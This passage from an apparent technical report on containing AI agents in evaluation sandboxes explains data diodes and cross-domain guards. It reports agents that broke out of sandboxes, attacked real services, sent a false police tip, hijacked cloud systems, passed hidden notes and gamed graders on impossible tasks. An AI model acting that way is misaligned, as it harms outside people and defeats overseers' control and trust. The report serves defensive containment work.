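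Instructions were also a weak boundary. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since. The drop is large, though the exact rates may not carry over to live runs because the replays started from selected points and used simulated tool results. An operator who wants an offline sandbox has to disconnect it and then check that it has no connection.

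Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to run cyber evaluations by default with no outside connection except to the model's own interface, and with the access keys kept outside the sandbox. Partners should verify this setup before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic's own cyber evaluations now run with a classifier that can block an apparent escape attempt before the action takes place.

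### Ending live access

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access when testing it, and in nine of the 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

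Agents also caused trouble outside cyberattack exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) lists cases in which Claude ran commands on outside servers, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal effect.

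Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came across a police page about an unsolved homicide and used a form to send in a made-up tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but did not mention forms. The police marked the tip as spam and never investigated it.

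Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension applies only to evaluations and lasts until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", a phrase Bot Mutiny quotes from Anthropic's report. This goes further than lengthening a list of forbidden actions would, and the police form shows why Anthropic might not want to rely on such a list.

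### Tasks that lacked something they needed

The agent that attacked OpenAI's package service on May 8 was supposed to be completing a spreadsheet, not taking a hacking test. The task referred to Google Drive files that the agent could not reach from its sandbox, though OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. Four days later, another agent in training needed a protein database file that it also could not reach, and it left a note on the package service to ask whether anyone had a copy. The message board grew out of requests like this one.

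ExploitGym had a similar problem on a larger scale. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model ever solved across many attempts. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47).

Wijk and colleagues call a task impossible if the flaw it specifies cannot actually be used to attack the target, so the unsolved tasks were not necessarily missing a file. Test makers sometimes find it hard to tell whether a task is impossible in this sense. The 93% alone does not show that impossibility led to the probing, because agents work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. The transcripts make the connection more convincing, because the agents that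 began looking for a way to cheat through the package service usually had impossible tasks.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions on Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to understand the program that scored their answers so that they could fool it. If Wijk and colleagues are right, extra packages or datasets would not have helped much in July, though removing the broken tasks might have.

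In two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude likewise turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. In the January incident, Claude broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. If an agent can report a missing file and stop, it has at least one acceptable way to finish.

Impossible tasks can do further harm in training, where a model may earn a reward for getting around the obstacle. One OpenAI agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the site didn't allow this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

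Anthropic tested a related idea by training a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, much more than it did before this training. Tasks that reward cheating are not quite the same as tasks with missing files, but a task that can be finished only by breaking the rules belongs to both groups. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems including broken tasks.

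Anthropic therefore asks its partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle before they run it. The equivalent check for dependencies is whether every file, package and tool a task needs is available inside the sandbox. This check matters more when the internet is cut off, because a task that relied on a live download becomes impossible unless somebody supplies a copy.

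## Data diodes: what one-way hardware guarantees

A data diode lacks the parts needed to carry data backwards, so unlike OpenAI's package service, it doesn't rely on flawless software to keep agents off the internet. Military and intelligence agencies have used diodes for decades, often to bring outside material into classified networks. Power plants use them in the opposite direction, to publish readings without letting anyone reach the machinery.

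### One light source and no return fibre

An ordinary fibre-optic link has two fibres, one for each direction. Each fibre runs from a light source at one end to a light detector at the other. A data diode carries data in only one direction.

*Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) describes in detail a typical example, the Fort Fox diode from the Dutch company Fox Crypto. The diode connects an upstream network, which sends data, to a downstream network, which receives it. A detector on the upstream side turns incoming light into an electrical signal, which drives a light source on the downstream side. A single fibre carries that light onward. The downstream port has no detector, so light sent back into it has no effect. The unit also contains no software, firmware or memory, so an attacker has nothing to reprogram.

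The Danish company Arbit (2025) instead uses a small module that plugs into the receiving server. The module has a detector but no light source, so it can't send light back up the fibre.

The Fort Fox unit and the upstream network send light to each other to establish their link. The light the unit sends upstream normally carries no information from the downstream network. But someone downstream who could switch the unit's power on and off could make this light flicker to send a message to an observer upstream. Fox Crypto therefore requires a power supply that nobody can control from the downstream network.

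### Why ordinary downloads fail

Most internet traffic, including package downloads, uses the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). A TCP connection opens with an exchange of messages, and the receiver acknowledges data as it arrives so that the sender can resend anything lost. Across a diode, the opening message arrives but the reply can't return, so the sender eventually gives up.

If the diode only lets data into the sandbox, a package install fails at its first request because that request can't leave. The operator therefore has to push files through the diode to fill a package mirror inside the sandbox.

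The sending side normally pushes data through the diode using the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which sends packets without opening a connection or waiting for acknowledgments. Most programs expect TCP, so an operator puts a server on each side of the diode to convert between the two protocols. These servers are called proxies, but neither can fetch anything through the diode on request.

### Sending a file blind

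Lidi is a free program from ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, for sending data over one-way links. An operator could use it to send an archive of Python packages to a mirror inside the boundary.

The sending proxy accepts an ordinary TCP connection from the machine that holds the archive and acknowledges the data itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls this a protocol break. The transfer therefore registers as successful on the source machine as soon as the sending proxy has the file, even if nothing reaches the other side of the diode.

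According to ANSSI's *Command line parameters*, lidi then cuts the data into large blocks and each block into packets. It also computes repair packets with a fountain code, which lets the receiver rebuild a block from almost any sufficiently large set of its packets. BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* describes a diode system that numbers its packets in sequence and can send all data over two diode links at once, in case one fails.

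The sending proxy transmits all this without detecting whether a receiver is switched on. Lidi also sends a short "heartbeat" message every five seconds. If none arrives for ten seconds, the receiving proxy warns its operator, but it can't warn the sender.

The receiving proxy collects the packets, discards any that fail a checksum (a short number computed from the contents), and rebuilds each block. Packets may arrive out of order, and the marker for the end of a transfer may arrive early or not at all, so the proxy waits for a set time before it gives up on missing data. The checksum is important because it is safer for a block to fail visibly than to be corrupted unnoticed. *Performance and fiability parameters*, the documentation for a modified version of lidi, warns that without the checksum the decoder can accept damaged packets and pass on corrupted blocks undetected.

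ANSSI's *Sending files with Lidi* describes an option for the sender to include a hash of the whole file, which the receiver can check. Like a registry's own hash, this catches transmission errors but not tampering at the source, here the sending proxy. A mirror therefore still needs signatures made before the file reached the proxy.

Once the file is complete, the receiving proxy may inspect its contents before delivering it over a new TCP connection. Arbit (2022) describes receiving software that runs filters on each file and diverts any that fail. If a block can't be rebuilt, the receiver can't ask for it again. Somebody has to notice the failure and tell the sender by another route, or the sender has to repeat transfers on a schedule.

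### A worked example: one terabyte

The faster version of the Fort Fox diode runs at 10 gigabits per second. With no overhead, sending a one-terabyte (10¹² bytes) dataset through it would take 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds.

By default, according to ANSSI's *Oneshot Lidi*, lidi uses blocks of 734,928 bytes and adds 2% repair data. With the standard maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes, headers take up 36 bytes and leave 1,464 for data. Each block therefore fills exactly 502 packets, and 2% adds about 10 repair packets, for a total of 512. Ethernet, the underlying network standard, adds another 38 bytes around each packet. The dataset needs about 1.36 million blocks, so the time is:

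1,360,678 blocks × 512 packets × 1,538 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second ≈ 857 seconds

That is a little over 14 minutes, including only about 17 seconds for the repair packets. An earlier version of the ANSSI documentation gives defaults of 10% repair data on blocks of 60,000 bytes. The table compares the two settings under the same assumptions about headers.

| | 2% repair, large blocks | 10% repair, small blocks |
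|---|---|---|
| Data packets per block | 502 | 41 |
| Repair packets per block | 10 | 4 |
| Time at 10 gigabits per second | 14 min 17 s | 15 min 23 s |
| Time at 1 gigabit per second | 2 h 23 min | 2 h 34 min |
| Packets a block can lose | 10 | 4 |

The protection 2% gives depends on the pattern of losses. If the link loses one packet in a thousand at random, the chance that any of the 1.36 million blocks loses more than 10 packets is about 1 in 80,000. If it loses one in a hundred, about 21,000 blocks (1.5%) fail.

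Real losses tend to come in bursts, such as when the receiving server falls behind. At 10 gigabits per second, 11 packets arrive in less than 14 millionths of a second, so even a very short gap can destroy a block. The small blocks carry five times the share of repair data, but a gap of just five packets still destroys one. A large memory buffer on the receiving server helps more with bursts. The earlier version of lidi requests about 1.07 gigabytes by default, enough to hold about 0.86 seconds of traffic at full speed. Sending the whole dataset a second time adds 14 minutes and repairs most of the remaining losses.

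These times assume that both servers keep up with the link, but their disks may be too slow. Even so, bulk transfer through a diode is practical. Choosing in advance which data to send is likely to take more work than sending it.

### Diodes and "unidirectional gateways"

A data diode with a suitable pair of proxies meets NIST's definition of a unidirectional gateway. Waterfall Security's *Data Diode and Unidirectional Gateways* quotes NIST and presents the gateway as the modern form of the diode. Owl Cyber Defense's brochure *Data Diodes and "Unidirectional Gateways"* applies the term "unidirectional gateway" to products that fall short of the certification standards for true diodes and may use any mixture of hardware and software. OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode* treats the two terms as synonyms. All three companies sell this kind of equipment and use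 the terms differently, so a buyer can't learn much from a product's name.

If a link has no hardware for the return direction, nothing can come back through it, even if an attacker controls every program on both sides. If a firewall rule or an operating system enforces the direction, an attacker who takes over that software may be able to reverse the flow. A product that enforces direction in software may still be much harder to break than a package proxy, because its software can be smaller and do only one job, but it needs the same scrutiny as any other software boundary. A few designs deliberately allow a little return traffic, such as the US Naval Research Laboratory's Pump, which lets limited acknowledgments back.

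### What an EAL7+ certificate covers

Diode sellers often advertise a rating of EAL7+ under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The standard's assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. EAL7 requires a formally verified design, which means a mathematical model of the product's security rule, along with independent testing and a search for weaknesses. The plus sign stands for extra requirements, such as a process for correcting flaws.

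The level describes how thoroughly evaluators checked a claim. The seller states that claim in a document called the security target, and for a diode the claim is very short. The rule in the Fort Fox target is that information may flow from upstream to downstream but not back. A device with no software and one rule is about as easy to verify formally as a device can be, so the level is strong evidence for this narrow claim.

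The claim does not cover the proxies. Arbit submitted only the plug-in module of its 10-gigabit diode for evaluation, leaving out the two servers and its own transfer software, which the security target lists as optional. The target also does not include a guarantee that data entering the diode will come out at the other end. Fox Crypto's certified product is also a single sealed unit, though the company offers a "complete suite" with proxy servers and software, according to its *Fox DataDiode Data Sheet* (2022). Arbit tells customers that its certificate is for the hardware. BAE Systems describes its whole "Data Diode Solution" as EAL7+ certified and lists file and email transfer among its functions, so a buyer would have to check the security target to learn which parts the certificate covers.

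In an agent sandbox, the receiving proxy is the first program inside the boundary to process data from outside, so a flaw in it could give an attacker a foothold next to the mirror. The diode would still prevent the attacker from sending anything back through it, but the attacker could alter packages before the agent installs them.

BSI (2026), Germany's federal cybersecurity office, certified only one version of the Arbit module, until February 2031, and only if it is installed according to the seller's guide. The module and guide are handed over together in person, and the installer must be competent at preventing signal leaks. BSI does not endorse the product, and it recommends regular reassessment where a user's risk management needs up-to-date results, because attack methods change. Other countries need not accept the full rating, because the worldwide recognition agreement covers this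 certificate only up to EAL2 and the European one only up to EAL4.

Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh also require that the two networks have no connection except Fort Fox units, all pointing the same way. This condition is easy to break by accident, because a maintenance cable, a shared management system or a wireless card would open a path around the diode even if the diode itself worked perfectly.

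### Which way the diode points

A diode protects different things depending on its direction.

| Diodes on the boundary | What they block | What they let through |
|---|---|---|
| One pointing into the sandbox | Secrets, requests and attacks going out | Malicious packages and misleading documents |
| One pointing out of the sandbox | Anything coming in, including packages | Secrets and harmful output |
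| One in each direction | Nothing by themselves | Whatever the filters on each path allow |

To supply dependencies, an operator needs a diode that points into the sandbox. This diode enforces the Bell–LaPadula secrecy rule for the sandbox but leaves the Biba integrity rule to whatever examines the files. It also protects outside systems from the agent. A malicious package can still arrive and run, but it can't send stolen data back through the diode or receive instructions that depend on what it found.

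A diode can't keep data inside the sandbox if there is another outbound link, such as the agent's connection to a language model on another company's servers. Even if packages arrive through a diode, tool results leave over that connection. To get the diode's full benefit, the operator also has to run the model inside the boundary.

Most operators also want to get results out, and the obvious way is to add a second diode pointing outward. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a pair of diodes, with separate filters for each direction, as a common way to build a two-way system. GCSB's *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025), part of New Zealand's information security manual, requires separate upward and downward paths in a two-way gateway between, say, a secret network and a less classified one. Each path must have its own diode and equipment.

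According to GCSB, separating the incoming and outgoing paths makes it much harder for an attacker to use the same path both to launch an attack and to get information out. It also lets the operator apply a strict format to outgoing results without restricting incoming packages in the same way.

A single diode physically prevents information from returning, but a pair of opposed diodes doesn't. A message can go in through one and the answer can come out through the other, so security depends on the filters. Owl Cyber Defense promotes paired diodes as a secure form of two-way communication, which they may be if the filters are good. Fort Fox's security target doesn't cover two opposed units, because it requires all units to point the same way. GCSB notes that gateways with separate paths generally handle only highly structured messages, which are much easier to check than an agent's free-form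 output.

Two diodes can also be placed in series with an inspection zone between them, which the Australian guidance calls a diode sandwich. If both diodes point toward the sandbox, an attacker who takes over the inspection machines can tamper with what goes in but can't get any data out of the sandbox.

### Could a diode have stopped the OpenAI incident?

In OPSWAT's article *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout*, Dutta proposes a fully isolated environment with its own package registry, which receives approved software through a diode. Dutta argues that this would have contained OpenAI's agents and blocked the attack "at every stage". Dutta is a senior product marketing manager at OPSWAT, and the article recommends two of the company's diodes. Its central observation is still correct. OpenAI relied on software to keep the agents in, and hardware with no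 return path doesn't fail in the way that software did.

The argument depends on the package service being the only way out. This is roughly true for the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI says the agents reached the internet mainly through flaws in the service. But a diode in front of the service would not have closed WebCache, which agents had used in May to write to Hugging Face.

On July 19, agents that had taken over the package service gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. They created public entry points that could have exposed some internal machines to internet traffic. Someone who can reconfigure a cloud network can add connections that its designers never planned. Customers also can't normally install a diode between two rented cloud machines, so OpenAI would probably have had to move these tasks to its own hardware.

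If OpenAI had done all this, the agents almost certainly could not have reached Hugging Face, mostly because of the isolation. An internal registry that staff filled by hand from disks would have stopped the attack equally well. The diode adds a way to refill the registry automatically without reopening a route out, which is useful but a smaller contribution than the article's title suggests. Dutta's table also includes no path for scores or transcripts, which OpenAI would need to learn anything from an evaluation. If a second diode carried them out, the environment would have a two-way path again.

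Dutta's other claims are weaker. One row of the table recommends keeping an authoritative copy of the test solutions in a protected zone that the agents can't reach. But the agents were looking for solutions on Hugging Face, which another company runs and which must accept public requests and uploads to work. OpenAI could not have put Hugging Face's servers behind a diode, though one at OpenAI could have stopped the agents from reaching them.

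The table also treats an internal registry as safe once it has no internet connection. Dutta's timeline starts on July 9 and omits the previous two months, when agents passed notes through the package service and took control of it. By July 20, responders were disabling 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Neither the notes nor the takeover required an internet connection, so an isolated registry that many sandboxes share could carry the same notes. One agent also replaced a trusted system image in the service's cache with its own version. Another task could have run that version, though OpenAI found no sign that any did. A diode on the outer boundary has no effect on traffic between the sandboxes and the registry behind it. Giving each sandbox its own read-only copy of the packages would have dealt with this more directly.

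A diode also would not have supplied what the agents lacked. The agent that tried to break into the package service on May 8 needed files from Google Drive, and a diode would have delivered them only if someone at OpenAI had known to send them. The missing protein database file would have been harder to supply. On May 13, another agent that needed it was allowed to read web pages but still failed to find it through public searches. That agent then used someone else's exposed credentials to look on Hugging Face. The 198 exploitation tasks that no model solved would also have remained unsolved. Agents facing such tasks behind a diode would still have had the same reasons to probe the registry, other sandboxes and the machines around them.

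## Cross-domain guards: how they inspect data and where they have failed

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction but doesn't restrict its content, so an operator who fills a package mirror through one still has to decide what may enter. On classified government networks, a guard usually checks each item against fixed rules. The guard is the core of a cross-domain solution, an assessed system that moves data between networks of different trust. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2019) describes a guard as a network proxy that also filters data for security. A guard alone may lack some of the controls that a full solution needs.

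Other equipment at a boundary does only part of this job.

| Equipment | What it examines | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Addresses, services and connections | Judge a file that arrives over a permitted connection |
| Virus scanner | File contents, for signs of known threats | Reliably recognise a threat that nobody has described |
| Data diode | Nothing | Tell a good file from a bad one |
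| Guard | The type, structure and contents of each item | Judge anything its rules do not cover |

According to the Australian guide, an ordinary network gateway controls connections and generally permits many services, while a cross-domain solution controls individual transactions and permits few. The cross-domain solution blocks everything by default and passes on data it has checked instead of routing the original traffic.

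### Importing a table of readings

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) developed a standard design for importing information from an untrusted source without letting malware in. Glasswall, which sells file-rebuilding software, sums up the approach as "transform and verify" in *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*. The NCSC is now deprecating this pattern and will replace it over time, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The law firm Osborne Clarke's bulletin *Cyber security* (2026) reports that the NCSC has promised new template patterns. The old steps are still useful to follow because the new guidance also describes a sequence of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves.

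Suppose an agent has to analyse temperature readings that a weather service publishes as a spreadsheet. Besides numbers, a spreadsheet can contain macros (small programs), comments and embedded files.

The guard first checks whether a file's extension matches the type its header indicates. It also unpacks archives and decrypts encrypted data so that its filters can read the contents. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists these measures in the gateway chapter of its *Information Security Manual*.

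Next, a converter turns the spreadsheet into comma-separated values, a plain text format with one row per line. This removes macros and embedded files, because the new format cannot store them. The converter is the most exposed part of the system, since it has to parse every feature of a complicated format in an untrusted file. A careful design therefore assumes that an attacker may take over the converter.

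The data then crosses a protocol break, as it does between the proxies on either side of a diode. Nexor's *Secure Delivery of a Payload* describes a break with two machines, a catcher that extracts the payload (here the plain table) and a thrower that sends it on. Malformed network messages from outside stop at the catcher. Nexor warns that attackers may still break into the catcher, tamper with the payload and try to attack the thrower from there. On a one-way path, a diode between the two machines prevents any reply from reaching the attacker. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes a device that performs the protocol break entirely in hardware logic, so there is no software at that point to exploit.

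On the far side, a separate verifier checks the table against a schema, a precise description of what the table may contain. For the temperature readings, a schema might require:

- a station number of exactly five digits;
- a date in one fixed form, no later than today;
- a temperature between −90.0 and 60.0, with one decimal place;
- no more than 100,000 rows, and no other fields.

The five-digit rule checks only the form of the data, while the limit on dates checks its meaning. The verifier can be very small because the table is so simple, and it doesn't rely on the converter working properly. An attacker who controls the converter can supply false temperatures, but can't get a macro past a rule that admits only digits, dates and decimal points. Glasswall's design runs its verification on a programmable chip, before the one-way transfer instead of after it.

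The guard releases a table if every row passes its checks. Under the Australian manual, operators should block files that are malicious or that they cannot inspect, and quarantine suspicious ones until someone has reviewed them. New Zealand's equivalent, GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), requires approval from a trusted source other than the originator. Such reviews are a limited safeguard because, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes, people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and get worse as the material becomes longer or more frequent. An agent that asks for hundreds of files a day would make review considerably harder.

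The Australian guide also says that a failed transfer should give users no security-related feedback, whereas the proxy that Zarov and colleagues built returns a reason for each refusal. Complete silence creates a risk with agents, because a missing file can lead them to start probing, as happened at OpenAI. It seems better to tell the agent that the file is unavailable and let it stop, without revealing which rule blocked the file.

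### Why rebuilding works better than searching for threats

Virus scanners depend on someone having already found and described the threat, or one much like it. The headings in Waterfall Security's *Cross Domain Solutions eBook* (2025) contrast anti-malware tools, which filter "known bad" content, with advanced rebuilding tools, which extract the "known good".

The Australian and New Zealand manuals both recommend scanning each file with several engines. A threat that is new to one scanner is probably new to another, so scanners tend to miss the same files in the cases that matter most. Adding a second scanner therefore helps less than it would if their misses were independent. With independent misses, two scanners that each missed 10% of malicious files would together miss only 1%.

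A guard can rebuild a file without knowing about any particular attack. It takes the file apart, discards anything that does not conform to the specification for its type, and writes a clean copy from the rest. Suppliers call this content disarm and reconstruction. The Australian Signals Directorate considers neutralising malicious content in this way more effective than detecting it, where a file allows it. It favours lossy conversions, which keep the business information but change the underlying bytes. The guide contains no measurements to support this, but the reasoning is good. An exploit usually depends on an exact arrangement of bytes, so it is unlikely to survive when different software writes the file again from scratch.

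GCSB's manual rates editing the original file, which it calls sanitisation, as less secure than converting it. Its example is removing JavaScript from PDF files. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, written for the US military research agency DARPA, Bratus rejects "input sanitization" outright for systems that need high assurance. A complex message is usually valid or invalid as a whole, so a filter that looks for a few bad sequences and patches them can miss the problem. Attackers have also used such patches to turn harmless input into harmful input.

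The Australian Signals Directorate nevertheless requires sanitisation as well as conversion. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because Bratus objects to spot checks and repairs but not to reading a whole file and writing a new one. Sanitisation is still reasonable as an extra step, or for a file type with no suitable simpler form, but it should not be the only safeguard applied to an untrusted file before it enters a sandbox.

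Even a perfect file conversion preserves the content's meaning, so converting a document to plain text removes its macros but leaves any instructions aimed at the agent.

### Tables rebuild well and packages do not

The value of rebuilding depends on what an agent needs from a dependency.

| Dependency | What a guard can do | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | Rewrite it as plain rows and check each value | False values within the permitted range |
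| Image | Unpack it, check it and write it again | Whatever the picture shows, including any words |
| Document | Convert it to plain text | Misleading claims and instructions |
| Software package | Check its archive, file types, name and signature | Whatever the code does |

Smooks (2021), the documentation of an open-source data-processing tool, gives an example of a filter for an image format that national security systems use to combine pictures with descriptive data. The filter unpacks the incoming file, checks that it is as expected and repacks it. A person examines any file that fails the check.

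A guard can inspect a package in the same way. Because a Python wheel is a zip archive, the guard can unpack it and reject unexpected file types. It can also compare the package's name and version with an approved list, and check a signature or hash. These checks catch damaged or substituted files and unapproved packages, but the guard passes the code inside through unchanged.

The guard could remove all executable content from the spreadsheet because the agent needed only the numbers, but an agent needs a package for its code. Converting a numerical library to a simpler format that cannot execute would make it useless. Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever carry out a particular harmful action. Analysts can still learn a lot about an individual program, but a guard that applies fixed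 rules to every incoming program cannot certify how those programs will behave.

Governments handle executable files differently. GCSB's manual requires agencies to block all executables and active content from entering a Confidential, Secret or Top Secret domain. Read literally, this rules out installing packages through the guard, although the manual also recommends a process for exceptions. The Australian Signals Directorate lets executables in but requires a gateway to run them automatically in a sandbox and monitor them for suspicious behaviour, such as unexpected network traffic or changes to the system's configuration.

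Watching a program run can expose crude malware, but it shows only what the program did in one environment over a limited time. A package may behave differently when another program calls it later. Running unknown code inside the guard also means the guard must contain that code, which is the operator's original problem on a smaller scale.

Rebuilding a package archive also changes its hash, even when the code inside stays the same. If the guard rebuilds a wheel, the new file no longer matches the hash its publisher recorded, and an installer that requires that hash will reject it. The operator can check the publisher's hash first, rebuild the archive and then record a new hash for use inside the sandbox. However, the sandbox then relies on the guard's record of where the package came from, which makes the guard a more valuable target for attackers.

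Some organisations wrap a complex file in a simple format that can cross the boundary safely. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a supplier's document, points out that somebody still has to verify the file and remove active code after unwrapping it on the other side. Wrapping a package protects the machines that carry it, but not the sandbox that runs it.

If an agent needs a commercial tool only to process one dataset, the operator can avoid importing the tool's code by running the tool outside the sandbox and importing the output as a table, which a guard handles well. This doesn't help an agent that has to write and test software.

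The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a cross-domain solution is likely to cost far more to run securely than other systems of similar scale, partly because it needs specialist administrators and a secure supply chain. It also advises limiting the number of permitted data types, because confidence in the checks falls as the data becomes more complex. Approval for one use does not automatically cover another. Guards therefore suit a sandbox that imports the same table every night much better than one for a general coding agent whose needs change with each task.

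NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) extends the approach beyond defence and intelligence to any organisation that expects targeted attacks and would be greatly harmed by one. It considers attackers who can find or obtain attacks on unknown flaws and chain several together. The agents in OpenAI's hacking evaluation fit that description. A guard would usually be excessive for an assistant that edits a company's website.

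### What the public record can show

Operators of classified networks have obvious reasons not to publish how their guards failed, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate, and a lack of reported failures is weak evidence that guards are reliable. The Australian guide lists many ways a cross-domain solution can fail but names no incident. Some of the best-known examples come from ordinary software that does similar work. They are good evidence that a kind of flaw exists but little help in estimating how often it occurs in guards.

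### Two programs that read one file differently

A guard checks a file with one program, and the sandbox opens it with another. Bratus describes messages in which two pieces of metadata disagree about an object's size or content, so components that rely on different pieces may interpret the message differently. If one of those components is a guard, it may approve content that the receiver never uses and miss what the receiver does use.

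A guard and the program that receives a file may read the file differently. The guard tests its own reading, but the safety of the sandbox depends on the receiving program's reading. When the two differ, even a correct test doesn't show whether the file is safe for that program.

Rebuilding the file helps here too. The guard discards f and writes a new file e(g(f)), where g(f) is what the guard read and e is its own encoder. The operator then needs only r(e(x)) = x for each permitted x, meaning that the receiver correctly reads files the guard has written. This is much easier to test than whether the guard and receiver agree on every file a stranger might send.

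Bratus warns that a signature can't be trusted if programs differ on which part of a file it covers. Hashing the entire file avoids this problem, but a valid hash doesn't guarantee that the guard and the installer will interpret the file the same way.

DARPA's Safe Documents programme, SafeDocs, addressed the source of such disagreements. Developers usually write parsers, the code that reads a data format, by hand from a specification that is partly in English. According to Bratus, specifications often give the size and type of each field in machine-readable tables but describe the relationships between fields only in prose. Each developer interprets the prose separately, and some forget a check.

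With the SafeDocs tools, a developer instead writes a formal model of the data format. The model specifies the fields, their exact encoding as bits and the relationships between them, such as the rule that the parts of an object cannot be longer than the whole. A generator turns the model into code that reads the data and checks every declared relationship before any other program uses the data. If the sender, guard and receiver all use code from the same model, they should read each message the same way. Bratus also recommends treating every departure from the specification as fatal, so that no program has to guess what a malformed file was meant to contain.

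The SafeDocs programme produced several languages for writing these models. One, DaeDaLus, generates parsers that cannot corrupt memory. Another, Hammer, works with several common programming languages. The programme also helps researchers study files as people actually use them. It contributed a collection of about eight million real PDFs and PolyFile, a tool that maps files that different programs display differently.

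The approach is most convincing where one organisation controls both ends of a link. Bratus wrote the recommendations for military sensor systems, where a buyer can require every supplier to use the same model. An operator who imports public packages doesn't control how publishers build them, and the standard installer has its own parser. Strict rules would probably also reject some harmless files, since files in public formats often depart from their specifications. The practical lesson for agent sandboxes is to rebuild archives in one plain form and reject anything ambiguous.

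SafeDocs also does not make code safe. Its Parsley language can describe the format of Linux executables, so a generated parser could confirm that a program is well formed, but a well-formed program can still steal data.

The Australian guide recommends using diverse software components so that one flaw does not defeat every layer. This seems to conflict with Bratus's advice to generate all the parsers from one model. The two recommendations are compatible if a guard uses different parsers as independent checks and blocks any file on which they disagree. The danger comes from letting one program approve a file and another interpret it without comparing how they parse it.

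### Permitted formats with room for more

Many document formats can hold active content, attachments and metadata that the reader never sees. An allowlist of file types does not exclude any of this. GCSB's manual notes that archives can bypass a filter that mishandles them, and so can encryption. Both manuals call for unpacking and decrypting files, applying the same checks to everything inside, and blocking whatever the guard cannot inspect.

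Descriptive data can cause harm even if nobody intends to use it. Bratus gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging program disclosed in 2021. Developers treated some data as passive information to record, but software acted on it. Log4Shell was not a guard failure, but letting descriptive fields through a guard unchecked relies on the same assumption, so those fields need the same validation as the rest of the file.

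Even a strict format leaves some room for unrelated data. Suppose a table has 100,000 temperature readings with three decimal places each, but the analysis needs only one. The two extra digits in each reading can take 100 values, so they can hold log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, or about 83 kilobytes across the table. Rounding each reading to one decimal place removes this space without affecting the analysis.

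The digits that remain after rounding can still carry a hidden message. The Australian Signals Directorate says that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data among valid data, so a system that handles complex types can only reduce the capacity of the hidden channel. It also says that searching for forbidden words will not stop a deliberate attempt to take data out. Some leftover capacity is tolerable in an import guard behind a diode, since the sandbox cannot reply through that path, but it would be more worrying in files that leave the sandbox.

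### Flaws in the filter software

*Secure input handling*, a set of lecture notes from Radboud University, traces most software security problems to input that an attacker has crafted to exploit a flaw. A guard's job is to process such input. Each format it accepts requires more code, so adding a file type for an agent's convenience also gives an attacker more code to search for flaws.

Bratus cites Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library that became public in 2014. The software used an unchecked value from an incoming message to decide how much memory to read, and included unrelated data in its reply. This was not a failure in a guard either, but it shows that one missing input check can make security code leak secrets. The danger is greatest in code that runs before a system has verified who sent the message. A guard has to read at least part of a file to find its signature,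 so even someone without a valid signature can reach that code.

The remedies are meant to make flaws rarer and limit what an attacker gains from the ones that remain. Bratus wants developers to stop writing parsers by hand for high-assurance systems, particularly in memory-unsafe languages such as C. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a reset after each session for components that process complex files, so that a successful attack on one file does not affect the next. It also recommends layered controls, so that no single failure opens the boundary.

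An attacker can also try to exhaust the filter instead of taking it over, for example with an archive that consumes excessive memory, disk space or processing time when unpacked. GCSB's manual recommends setting limits, blocking any file that exceeds them and alerting an administrator. Above all, the guard should stop passing files when its checks stop working. The Australian guide allows for settings such as hospitals and power stations, where a blocked data path may itself be dangerous. Most agent sandboxes can wait, provided the task allows the agent to stop without the file.

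### Settings and management interfaces

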